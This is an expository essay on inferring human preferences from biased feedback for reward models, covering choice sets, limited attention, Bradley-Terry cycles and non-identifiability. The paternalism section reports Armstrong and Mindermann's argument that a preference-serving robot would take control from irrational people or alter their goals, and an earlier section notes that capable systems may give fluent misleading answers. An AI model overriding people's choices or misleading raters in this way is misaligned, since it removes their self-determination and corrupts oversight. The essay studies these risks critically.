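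Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with a person who dislikes both lava and delay but has only two poor paths to choose between. She picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot assumes she could choose from both of these paths and some others, it correctly infers that she dislikes lava. But it also wrongly infers that she likes delay, because the assumed set includes shorter paths with just as much lava. If the assumed set omits the path she rejected, her path is the longest in the set and has the most lava, so the robot infers that she likes both lava and delay.

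The peanut example is an exception to the rule that larger sets avoid the worst case. The shopper saw only one packet, so she rejected nothing, and her purchase was the worst item in the robot's set even though that set contained everything she considered. Seeing only one option is an extreme case for a shopper, but it may be fairly common for someone who reads the first of two long answers and skips the second.

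The regret figures shouldn't be applied to real feedback, because the main experiment used tiny maps, only demonstrations as feedback, and random choice sets, which Freedman and colleagues call unrealistic. The logic does carry over, in that the size of the error depends less on how many options the robot gets wrong than on whether the person missed something better and whether the robot accounts for what she turned down.

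### Whether to assume too many options or too few

A designer will never know the human's set exactly, so Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a large set for the robot. A larger set makes the dangerous overlapping case less likely, and the extra options are harmless or even useful if the human did consider the best option.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) recommend the opposite in *I Know What You Meant*. Their example is a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. She wants the cup upright, but the controls are so awkward that the best she can do is spill three-quarters of the coffee. Most possible movements would have spilled less, so a robot that assumes she could have made any of them infers that she wants the coffee spilled.

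They prove that a robot that assumes too large a set of options can, at worst, become certain of the wrong reward. If it assumes too small a set, the worst case is that the set contains only the demonstration itself, so the robot learns nothing. They regard learning nothing as the safer failure.

The proofs assume a person who never errs. Extra options can then only rule out explanations of her choice, so a robot that assumes too large a set of options is always at least as confident as it should be. This no longer follows if she can err, because an extra option that is nearly as good as her choice, by her real preferences, makes that choice less probable under the true explanation and can leave the robot less confident. Freedman and colleagues found that robots with too large a set tended to be underconfident, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey found overconfidence even in simulations with fallible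 people. The two groups used different tasks, and neither result seems to hold in general.

The recommendations conflict less than they appear to, because both avoid the overlapping case. Adding options restores the ones she really rejected, but it may also add a better one she never noticed. Removing options eliminates the better ones she never noticed, along with some genuine evidence. Removal seems more promising for errors that come from salience, since the worry there is that she overlooked something good. But in a comparison of two answers, removing the one she may not have read leaves only one option, which makes the label worthless.

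The robot also cannot watch until it has seen everything she can do, because people demonstrate to get what they want and so rarely show their worse options. In one of Jonnavittula and Losey's calculations, a person who chooses fairly reliably (β = 5) has two possible movements, one clearly better than the other. After 50 demonstrations, the chance that she has shown the worse one at least once is at most 29 per cent.

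Their own method starts from her demonstration and adds others she could probably have given. These are versions with small random slips, with fewer joystick commands, or with commands that change less often, which the method assumes are no harder to produce than the original. Ten students tried it on three tasks that the controls made impossible to do properly. The robot came closer to the intended reward than when it assumed the students could do anything or when it considered only random slips. That is encouraging, but the students knew what a good demonstration would look like and were limited only in carrying it out, whereas overlooking the peanuts is a failure of attention.

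### Attention as a matter of degree

A choice set is all or nothing: an option is in it or it isn't. Somebody comparing two chatbot answers has usually looked at both, and the question is how well. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a preprint from July, proposes a formula for this:

log odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (true reward of A − true reward of B)

In the standard model, β is a single number. Here it can differ from pair to pair, and it measures how strongly the true difference in reward affects the choice. It is high when one answer is plainly incoherent and low when the flaw is a false step in a long argument. If β is zero, the choice carries no information about which answer is better. The other term, η (eta), covers influences on the choice that don't depend on true reward, such as salience, the order of the answers, and the person's default choice.

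Some of the snack results fit this form well. In Dai and colleagues' first experiment, β would be the weight people gave to taste and η the small boost from brightness. The deadline seems to have lowered β and left η unchanged. Kunar and colleagues' red numbers fit less well. They helped some streams and hurt others, so η would have to change sign with the content of the stream. The formula permits this because η can take any value for any pair, but then it only describes the bias without predicting it.

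The form of the formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people choose how much attention to give a decision. A person decides how closely to study a pair by weighing the benefit of a better choice against the effort of getting the information. If she sometimes chooses each option, then for any given state of the facts, the log odds of her choice equal a default tendency plus the difference in payoff divided by the effort per unit of information. β is the reciprocal of that effort, so it is higher for pairs that are easier to check.

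Xing describes the formula as motivated by this theory, not derived from it. The theory gives the odds for one particular state of the facts, and averaging over many states does not in general give the same formula. If the person already knows which option is better, she takes it, and the log odds are infinite. In the theory, the default tendency follows from what she expected beforehand and how much effort it takes to look, whereas Xing lets η take any value so that it can include the effects of order and format. The algebra that follows requires only the formula, not the theory. Whether people who give feedback behave this way is a separate empirical question.

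### Close calls and hidden differences

Suppose two answers differ by 0.2 points of true reward and a rater examines them carefully, with β = 1 and no outside push. The log odds that she picks the better answer are 0.2, so she picks it 55 per cent of the time. Suppose two other answers differ by 4 points because one contains a serious error, but the error is so hard to spot that β is only 0.05. The log odds are 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so she again picks the better answer 55 per cent of the time.

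Xing says the first pair is hard to judge because the answers are close in quality, and the second because the difference is hidden. A Bradley-Terry learner infers the same gap of 0.2 for both. This is right for the first pair, but it understates a serious error in the second, and more labels only make the estimate of the wrong gap more precise. A small bias can then reverse the preference. If the flawed answer is worded more confidently and this shifts the log odds by 0.5 in its favour, they fall to −0.3, and people pick the sound answer only 43 per cent of the time. The same shift would barely change their choices if they could see a gap of 4 points.

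Xing argues that the hidden kind is the one to worry about in AI training, because a capable system's misleading answer is likely to be fluent, and its flaws will take a lot of effort to find. If raters split almost evenly between two answers about drug doses, for example, both answers may be fine, or nobody may have checked them.

### Uniform attention, and a steady pull towards a format

The learner's errors depend on how β and η vary across pairs. In the simplest case, a rater gives everything the same limited attention and has no outside push. If three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 0.5 throughout, the learned scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. These are half the true rewards, but their order and proportions are right. Because the scale of a reward model is arbitrary, this kind of inattention does no lasting harm, except that researchers need more labels.

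Next, suppose attention is uniform but people favor a certain style. Let the rewards be 2 for the best answer, A, 1 for the middling one, B, and 0 for the worst, C. Only B has confident headings and bullet points, which add 1.5 to its log odds against either of the others. With β = 1, the log odds are 2 for A over C, 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 for B over C, and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 for B over A. Scores of 2 for A, 2.5 for B and 0 for C reproduce all three log odds exactly.

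Formally, if each item has its own pull b, and η for any pair is the difference between the two pulls, then the learned score of an item is

β × its true reward + its pull

The Bradley-Terry model fits such data exactly but counts the pull as part of the reward, so better fitting can't remove the pull. In this example the learner ranks B first. Xing gives familiar formats and concise answers as examples of what such a pull might favour.

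The formula also shows why careless reading makes style count for more. If β falls from 1 to 0.5 and the pull stays the same, the scores become 1 for A and 2 for B, and B's lead over A doubles.

### When no set of scores fits

The third possibility is that people examine some pairs more closely than others. To see what goes wrong, think of the scores as heights. If A stands 3 metres above B, and B stands 2 metres above C, then A has to stand 5 metres above C. A walker who goes from A to B to C and back to A must return to the height she started from. Likewise, if the log odds come from scores, they have to add up to zero around any loop:

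(log odds of A over B) + (log odds of B over C) + (log odds of C over A) = 0

Xing proves the converse, that if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, some set of scores fits them exactly. One can find these scores by giving any one answer a score of zero and adding up the log odds along a path from it to each of the others, because every path to a given answer has the same total. If one loop doesn't sum to zero, no set of scores fits the log odds exactly, and a reward model of any size can't fit them either, because it also gives each answer one number.

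Uniform attention passes the test, and so does a steady pull towards a format. Uneven attention usually fails it, because people then see some gaps at nearly full size and others as almost nothing, so the perceived gaps no longer add up. A loop that fails is called a cycle, even if people don't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The majority preferences may be in a consistent order, with only the margins inconsistent. A cycle also doesn't prove that attention was uneven, since pooling the choices of people with different tastes can produce one too.

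Researchers fit Bradley-Terry models whether or not the condition holds, and the procedure returns estimates either way. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes a result statisticians have long known, that when the condition fails the estimates move towards the best transitive approximation, meaning the closest set of predictions that a single ranking could produce. Xing shows that when the log odds are small, the fit is approximately ordinary least squares, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. This is because the curve that turns log odds into probabilities is almost straight near 50 per cent. Least squares keeps the part of the log odds that scores can represent and discards the cyclic part.

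### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Discarding the cyclic part can reverse a ranking. Xing shows this with three items whose true rewards are A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. No default, salience or order effect is at work, so η is zero everywhere. With ε standing for some small number, the log odds are

- A over B: ε
- A over C: ε
- B over C: 5ε

Suppose B and C are two versions of the same computer program, and C is missing a line. The difference is obvious when they are side by side. A solves the problem by a different and better method, but a rater has to work through A to see that it is better, whether it is compared with B or C. In Xing's formula, β is ε for A against B, ε/2 for A against C (where the true difference is 2), and 5ε for B against C.

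All three majorities favour the better program. But the loop from A to B to C and back gives ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, which is not zero, so no scores fit. Fix C's score at 0, call the other two scores a and b, and suppose that people compare all three pairs equally often. Least squares then picks the a and b that minimise

(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε, so a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. The learner ranks B above A, although A is the best program and most people who compared the two chose A.

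The loop has a surplus of 5ε that the scores cannot represent, and least squares removes it by subtracting 5ε/3 from each leg. B's lead over C is large enough to stay positive. A's lead over B was only ε, so it becomes −2ε/3, and the fitted scores rank B above A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) provide another way to explain it in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They studied hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but that the reward model never receives, such as who the rater was or what she failed to notice. They prove that if every pair is equally likely to come up, the Bradley-Terry model ranks items by their average win rate, which is an old voting rule called the Borda count. When ε = 0.4, people choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent, and B over C 88 per cent. A's average win rate is 60 per cent, while B's is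 64 per cent, the average of 40 per cent against A and 88 per cent against C. B comes first because it beats a weak opponent by a wide margin. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes a known weakness of this kind in the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head.

This complicates the earlier conclusion that random error averages out with more data. No rater in the example is biased towards B. Each is only imprecise, and more so about some pairs than others, yet the learner still infers the wrong order even with unlimited data. Errors average out only if they are spread fairly evenly across pairs, or at least in a way that the learner's model allows for.

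### How easily the reversal happens

The least-squares result is an approximation for small log odds. Xing reports that the reversal still occurs in an exact calculation at ε = 0.4, with scores of about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. At ε = 1, where people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, the exact scores are in the right order, at about 2.01 for A and 1.68 for B. On these numbers, the order changes at about ε = 0.63, where 65 per cent of people choose A over B. The reversal can therefore affect rankings where people only narrowly prefer the better item, which in Xing's terms includes all the pairs where the difference is well hidden.

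The example also assumes very uneven attention, with β ten times as high for B against C as for A against C, but a smaller difference can still flip the order. If the two comparisons involving A receive equal attention, then in the small-log-odds approximation the order flips once people attend to B against C more than four times as closely as to those two. The theory cannot show whether attention to real chatbot answers varies that much.

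The ranking from a Bradley-Terry fit also depends on how often researchers ask about each pair. If people compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, least squares gives that result more weight and A returns to the top, even though nobody's judgement has changed.

The setting of these results also differs from the usual way of training a chat assistant. Xing considers one prompt with a fixed list of answers and assumes that the learner knows the log odds exactly. In practice, estimating log odds requires many people to judge the same pair, and finding a loop requires judgments of at least three answers to the same prompt. If each prompt has only two answers, there are no loops, so any log odds will fit, and the hidden differences pass into the reward model without even a cycle to indicate them. A neural network does connect different prompts, because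 it scores them all on shared features, and uneven attention could plausibly cause similar conflicts there. Xing leaves that extension to future work.

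## Theory: whether preferences and biases can be separated

The learners in the previous section went wrong because they assumed that people examine their options carefully. A learner could instead allow for people overlooking things, favouring confident wording and buying what catches the eye. It could then try to infer both what a person wants and how her biases affect her choices. Choices alone cannot determine both, however many the learner observes.

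### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. One is her reward function. The other is a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and so contains all her rationality and all her biases. Together they produce her policy, the full rule for what she does in every situation:

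planner(reward) = policy

The learner can observe only a person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann make the learner's task as easy as possible by assuming that it already knows the whole policy and can predict everything the person will do. They then ask which reward underlies that policy.

Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. They prove it in one step, by choosing a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it is given. If the peanut shopper has such a planner, she buys the flashy packet whether she loves flashy packaging or hates it.

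Her purchases therefore fit several very different accounts:

- She is fully rational. Her reward function gives her a point for doing exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly anti-rational. Her reward function takes away a point for doing exactly what she does, and she always picks the worst option.
- She wants nothing in particular, and her planner produces the purchases regardless.
- She wants cheap peanuts but buys only what she notices.

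All four accounts predict the same purchases, even if somebody swaps the wrappers, because each pair of planner and reward can cover that situation too. Watching her in more situations therefore does not help. This ambiguity matters, unlike the one about the scale of rewards, because the accounts differ on what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a robot does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function it cannot rule out.

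People infer each other's preferences and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. The researchers in the snack experiments relied on one such assumption when they took a person's unhurried ranking as the measure of what she liked and counted a hasty choice against it as an error. The assumption is reasonable, but the data did not establish it. Someone who believed that snap decisions reveal what people really like could have read the same results as evidence that the rankings were biased.

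### Whether simplicity picks out the intended account

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule would not eliminate the theory that the shopper is anti-rational, even though it sounds contrived. They measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and their argument has three steps.

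First, a program can generate the policy by running any fitting planner on its reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Second, a short program can build each of the three odd pairs from the policy. For the fully rational pair, the reward gives a point to whatever action the policy takes, and the planner takes the action with the most points. Third, the odd pairs are therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest fitting pair.

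A similar trick reverses the intended account. It puts one minus sign in front of the reward, so that the shopper wants expensive peanuts and few of them, and another in front of the planner, so that it acts on the opposite of whatever reward it is given. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour is unchanged, and the reversed account is at most two minus signs longer than the intended one.

The effect of a small difference in length depends on how strongly the learner favours simplicity. Under the usual rule, each extra bit of program halves a theory's prior probability, so a theory 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less probable. Evidence cannot close that gap here, because both theories predict every choice equally well. Two theories whose lengths are within a small constant of each other can therefore differ greatly in probability, and the details of the programming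 language could decide which one the learner favours. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could deliberately design a language that makes the intended pair the shortest, but their claim concerns reasonable languages, in which operations such as negation and finding a maximum are short.

The weakest step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the intended pair is more complex than the odd ones, and there is a good argument against it. The shortest way to describe everything a chess player would do may be to state her goal and how she searches for moves, because a list of her moves in every position would be enormous. Likewise, the shortest description of the shopper's policy might be "wants cheap peanuts, buys what she notices". The odd pairs would then contain the intended pair plus some extra description, so the intended pair would be simpler by a few bits.

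Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by arguing that a reasonable account of a person's biases contains many facts that her behaviour does not supply. The account has to specify how far an irrelevant number shifts the price she would pay, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on who is judging, since Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in a study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. A complete policy does include how she would answer questions about her own mistakes, but her answers would vary with the order of the questions, so somebody would still have to decide which to trust. Nobody has measured the description lengths involved, and the conjecture remains open.

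Another objection is that the same argument would imply that physicists can't find the laws of physics. They also split what they observe into laws and initial conditions, and they could split it in absurd ways, for instance by putting the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions. If physicists can use simplicity to find the laws, perhaps it can be used to find preferences too. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post about the paper, compares general relativity with a variant that makes identical predictions. Choosing between those two theories makes no practical difference because either can be used to make predictions, but choosing between two accounts of the shopper matters a great deal, because a robot designed to help her will buy different peanuts depending on which account it uses.

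A learner could get around the theorem by examining how a person reaches a decision as well as what she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker against Bob. She may want his money and think that she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think from his confident manner that his cards are better. Her call is consistent with either explanation. If Alice were a computer program, someone who knew what its variables stood for could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Since Alice is human, someone would first have to find the equivalent variables in her brain.

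### The same problem in comparisons

Xing proves a corresponding result for the comparisons used to train reward models. In the formula from the previous section, the log odds of choosing A over B are an outside push, η, plus β times the true difference in reward. Suppose somebody proposes any set of true rewards at all, along with any levels of attention. The outside push can then make up the difference:

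η = observed log odds − β × (proposed reward of A − proposed reward of B)

For example, suppose 73 per cent of people choose A over B, so the log odds are about 1, and let β be 1. One analyst claims that A is better by 2 points, which fits the votes if some feature of the display pushes people towards B by 1. A second analyst claims that B is better by 3 points, which fits if the display pushes people towards A by 4. Both accounts predict the same votes, so neither more votes of the same kind nor a larger neural network can show which is right.

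The result is less discouraging in practice than it looks, because it allows the push to be any size for any pair, and experiments can limit that size. If researchers show the same two answers in random order and find that putting an answer first adds 0.2 to its log odds, the second analyst cannot attribute a push of 4 to position and would have to find another source for it.

If the learner assumes that there are no outside pushes (η = 0), it can recover the ranking of every pair that people compared, but not the sizes of the gaps. For the three computer programs from the previous section, the true rewards must then agree with the majority in every pair, so the only possible order is A, B, C. This is the right order, which the Bradley-Terry fit got wrong at small log odds. But A's lead over B could be 1 point or 100, because a lower β would offset the larger lead. The learner also has to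 assume that salience, order and format have no effect, which it already had reason to doubt.

### How much one label can tell

Even without an outside push, the probability of each label depends only on the product of attention and the difference in reward. Collecting more labels gives a more accurate estimate of that product, but no information about how it divides into its two factors. Labels therefore can't distinguish the close pair from the hidden error in the previous section, because both give the same probabilities.

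Xing expresses this with Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes as an unknown quantity changes. When β and the gap are both unknown, the information matrix has rank one, so the data constrain only one combination of the two. A learner can raise one and lower the other without making the labels less probable.

If the learner knows β, it can recover the gap, but it needs more labels when attention is low. When the log odds are small, halving β halves the difference between the choice probability and 50 per cent. Random error in the observed percentage shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many labels.

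Xing derives a minimum number of labels that any method needs. Suppose one answer is better by exactly 1 point, and the learner has to say which one with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. By Xing's formula, the learner needs at least 4 labels if β is 1, 14 if β is 0.5, 53 if β is 0.25, and about 1,300 if β is 0.05. If β is zero, no number of labels is enough.

The reason raters disagree affects which comparisons are worth collecting. In the standard model, a label carries the most information when people are evenly split, which favors collecting more labels on those pairs. But if people are split because nobody can see the difference, more labels of the same kind add very little. The learner could gain more from fewer comparisons if raters had more time or better help with each one.

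Response times carry some information that labels lack. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenter had set the angles, so the true difference was known. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer.

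That is a small amount per judgement, and judging tilted bars is very different from judging essays. A rater may also answer quickly because she stopped reading. Still, when raters split evenly on a pair, they are more likely to have found the two options nearly equal if they took a long time than if they answered at a glance. Annotation platforms typically record response times already.

### Inferring what somebody noticed

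Economists have asked a similar question about shoppers whose attention nobody can observe. Without assumptions about what shoppers notice, any choices are consistent with any preferences. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (Cheung, Lin and Sheu, 2026) gives the standard construction, in which a person notices only one option each time she chooses. If she buys apricot jam on 60 per cent of her trips, the construction assumes that apricot was the only jam she noticed on those trips, so her tastes play no part. This corresponds to a planner that ignores the reward.

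Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay showed in *Revealed Attention* (2012) how much can be achieved with one modest assumption. They assume that removing an option a person had not noticed does not change which other options she notices. Suppose a shopper chooses apricot jam over blackberry and cherry, but chooses cherry when the shop runs out of blackberry.

If she had not noticed the blackberry jam, its absence would not have changed what else she noticed, and she would have taken apricot again. She took cherry, so she must have noticed the blackberry on the first trip. She still chose apricot on that trip, so she prefers apricot to blackberry. A learner can infer both what she noticed and what she prefers from her choices, without tracking her eyes.

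Her choices do not show how she ranks cherry. She may like cherry best but have overlooked it when the shelf was full. Or she may like apricot better but have overlooked apricot once the blackberry was gone, since removing an option she had noticed can have any effect on which others she notices.

The restriction could also fail when salience affects what she notices, because how much an item stands out depends on what surrounds it. Removing a dull jar that she never noticed might make its neighbour less conspicuous. The method also doesn't work for ordinary comparisons of two answers, because removing the losing answer leaves only one.

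Cheung and colleagues add outside influences, such as recommendations on a shopping site. In their model, a recommendation enters the set of products a person considers with some probability, which they call permeation. If it enters, it may displace the products she would otherwise have considered. Both effects mislead a learner that assumes people always choose the available product they like best. A shopper who ignores a recommended product may never have considered it, and one who buys it may have overlooked something she likes better because of the recommendation.

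An analyst who sees only the recommendations and the purchases can always explain the data by assuming that the recommendations never led shoppers to consider a product. The analyst can still set an upper limit on how often they did. Suppose a site recommends a shopper's favourite product on every visit and she buys it on 10 per cent of them. She would have bought it whenever she considered it, so the recommendation led her to consider it on at most 10 per cent of visits. However, the analyst has to assume which product is her favourite, and a different assumption gives a different limit.

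To get a lower limit on the influence of recommendations, Cheung and colleagues assume that, as far as the shopper's own attention goes, removing a product never makes her less likely to consider a given group of the remaining ones. If such attention alone could not produce her pattern of purchases, then within the model the recommendations must be responsible, and the data imply some minimum influence. In simulations, this assumption also ruled out many wrong rankings of the products. However, the simulated shoppers followed the model, and real shoppers may not.

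### Which errors a learner can tolerate

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some degree, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for learners that infer a reward function from a person's behaviour over many steps. Their results assume unlimited data.

A learner that assumes people always act optimally can tolerate no error in that assumption. A learner that assumes they are Boltzmann-rational can tolerate some error, and how much depends on what it needs to learn. If it only needs to find the best behaviour, the person's mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as in every situation she takes the best action more often than any other and has some chance of taking each of the others. If it needs to rank all possible ways of behaving, it can tolerate only a wrong value of β.

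The condition about the best action explains why the robot in the peanut example goes wrong once the shopper buys the flashy packet more often than any other.

This is consistent with Xing's example of the three programs, where every majority was right but the learned ranking was wrong. Skalse and Abate's guarantee applies only when the observed behaviour is possible under the learner's model, and no set of scores could produce the votes in that example.

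These learners also need an accurate estimate of how much the person discounts the future, and errors in it are more damaging. Suppose a woman gives tomorrow half the weight of today. She takes a treat worth 6 today over one worth 10 tomorrow, because the later treat feels worth only 5. A learner that assumes she gives tomorrow 90 per cent of today's weight infers that the later treat is worth less than 6.7 to her.

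Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that even a tiny error in the discount rate removes any useful guarantee about the learned reward function. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all behaviour the same way. If the learner assumes a discount rate that is wrong by any amount, it cannot guarantee that its reward function will be less than 0.5 from the person's true one, and two reward functions that far apart are nearly unrelated. The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead to, such as how a joystick moves a robot's arm.

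A third result is that people with opposite preferences can behave almost identically. Suppose somebody with β = 1 prefers turning left to turning right by 0.01 points. She turns left 50.25 per cent of the time, while somebody with the opposite preference does so 49.75 per cent of the time. A slight error in the human model could account for the difference, so the learner might infer the opposite of either person's preference.

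These are worst cases over all conceivable reward functions, so they do not show that large errors are common. Skalse and Abate note that a learner might avoid some of them by considering fewer reward functions, as long as it doesn't exclude the true one. Their measure also does not capture how strongly people care. A person who is nearly indifferent between left and right loses little if a robot gets her preference backwards. The result is more worrying when people behave almost randomly because they are not paying attention, since the learner may then reverse a strong preference.

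### Whether there is a true preference to recover

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference only when asked for one, and that the way they are asked helps shape it. The argument so far has assumed instead that people already have true preferences and that the difficulty is finding them.

His best-known evidence comes from experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein on pairs of bets. One bet offers a good chance of a modest prize (say, a 90 per cent chance of £10), and the other offers a small chance of a large prize (say, a 10 per cent chance of £90). Many people choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. A learner that infers their preferences from choices will therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that asks for prices, and neither has obviously measured the preference wrongly.

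Armstrong and Mindermann cite a related experiment by Slovic and Amos Tversky. People disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one side. This complicates the working definition of a true preference as the ranking a person would give after weighing everything relevant, because that ranking might depend on which argument the person heard last.

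The best reply to Slovic's objection is that many preferences are stable. The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people discover consistent preferences through practice and feedback, and that the anomalies are most common in unfamiliar tasks. Hungry people's rankings of snacks predicted most of their choices when they had time to look. On this view, the objection is strongest when people judge kinds of things they have not judged before, as raters may well be doing when they compare two long answers to a stranger's question.

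*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a way to judge what is good for people without assuming that they have a true preference. It separates the options from the conditions under which a person chooses, such as the options' order or packaging. These conditions may affect what she picks but should not affect anyone's view of what is good for her. Option A counts as better than option B if she never picks B when A is available, whatever the conditions.

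By this rule, the cheap peanuts are better for the shopper if she takes them under every kind of packaging. If she takes them when the packets look alike but takes the expensive ones when those are flashier, the rule leaves the two unranked. Critics object that it will leave most interesting cases unranked, since biases matter only where conditions change choices. If "never" is taken literally, a single careless purchase of the expensive peanuts is also enough to leave the two unranked.

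Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. For example, an American who looks the wrong way before stepping into a London street has not shown a preference for being hit by a car. Likewise, if the analyst discarded the trips on which the shopper never saw the cheap packet, the cheap peanuts would rank first. But somebody has to decide which conditions are irrelevant and which choices to discard. These decisions are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say are unavoidable, although here they are at least explicit.

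Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), object to the very idea of correcting choices for bias. They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe this inner agent exists. Suppose a man takes cake when the cafeteria puts cake first and fruit when it puts fruit first. He has not necessarily reasoned badly either time. Even a perfect reasoner might want cake more when he sees it, and he could not use logic to work out which desire is the real one.

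This argument is strong for the cake but weaker for the peanuts, because the shopper did not know that the cheaper packet existed. If somebody shows it to her and she wants to swap, she has recognised the mistake by her own judgement, and there is no need to assume an inner agent. Many of the errors that worry AI researchers are of this kind, such as a rater failing to spot a false statement. A liking for a warm tone or a tidy layout is closer to the cake, since a person may know exactly what is influencing her and be content with it.

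### The charge of paternalism

A system that corrects for bias acts on an estimate of what a person would want rather than on what she chose. Sugden and others regard this as paternalism, and Armstrong and Mindermann show how far such paternalism could go. Suppose a robot has a person's reward function and can either leave her alone or take over her decisions. If she is not fully rational, some of her choices earn less reward than the best available ones. By the robot's calculation, taking over is always at least as good for her and usually better. They conclude that a robot that best served human preferences would take control away from an irrational human.

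Uncertainty about the reward function can make this worse. Suppose the robot can also change what the person pursues, and assigns a 1 per cent probability to the idea that whatever she pursues afterwards is what she really wants. On a scale from 0 to 100, leaving her alone scores 40. Making her pursue something very easy scores 100 if that idea is right, and 39.8 by her original preferences. The expected score for changing her is therefore 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 39.8, or about 40.4, so the robot changes her. The numbers are invented, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe a mild version that could already happen, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the product.

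They suggest defining a machine as having overridden a person's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves those preferences badly. Because this definition has no neutral starting point, a machine also overrides her preferences if it merely fails to make her perfectly rational. They acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture ideas such as self-determination. A person may value making her own decisions, including some bad ones, and a reward function that scores only the results will miss this.

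Defenders of correction can reply that taking choices at face value is not neutral either, because it lets whoever designs the packets or orders the answers influence what the learner concludes the shopper wants. A robot can also correct for bias without overriding the shopper. If it suspects she overlooked the plain packet, it can show her the packet and let her choose again. If the robot is wrong, she loses a few seconds, whereas buying the plain packet for her would leave her with peanuts she didn't want.

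## Simulations in which the true reward is known

Corrections for bias are hard to test on real people because researchers can only infer people's preferences from what they choose and say. In a simulation, researchers write a program with a reward function and a bias that they chose, let a learner watch the program's choices, and compare the reward function the learner infers with the one they wrote. Freedman and colleagues did this with their lava maps, using overlooked paths as the bias.

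Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why they simulated people instead of recruiting real ones. Experimenters can't choose which biases a real person has, since people have a mixture of them, some still undiscovered. Experimenters could ask people to state their reward functions, but if a bias also affected those statements, they would be checking the learner against the wrong reward functions without ever finding out. However, a simulated person has only the biases somebody thought to program.

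### Programming a bias

Most of the simulated people in this research plan several steps ahead. A rational planner works out how good each position is with the Bellman equation:

value of a position = the highest, over the available actions, of the average of [immediate reward + γ × value of the next position]

The average is over the positions an action might lead to, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Chan and colleagues created biases by changing one part of this equation at a time. A lower γ makes the planner short-sighted. Inflating the probability of good outcomes makes it optimistic, and treating chance events as more predictable than they are gives it an illusion of control. Replacing "the highest" with a Boltzmann average adds random error. Each change has a setting that controls its strength, so researchers can start with a nearly rational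 planner and gradually increase the bias.

The errors in the early simulations are all errors in planning rather than attraction to a bright packet or a confident answer, so these simulations bear on salience only indirectly.

### The cost of a wrong human model

Chan and colleagues' simplest worlds had ten positions, with two actions in each. Three of the positions gave a reward when the agent left them, and each reward could take one of four values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The learner observed up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its score rose with the probability it gave to the true reward function. A learner that did not use the behaviour would give each of the 64 functions the same probability, about 1.6 per cent.

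"Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference" (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that a learner that treats a systematically biased person as merely noisy can do worse than one that makes no inference, because its observations move it further from the true reward. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed random error.

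A learner that knew the bias exactly could often learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. With enough data, this held for every bias tested except a distorted view of gains and losses. But the comparison used the best setting of each bias, and many other settings made inference worse.

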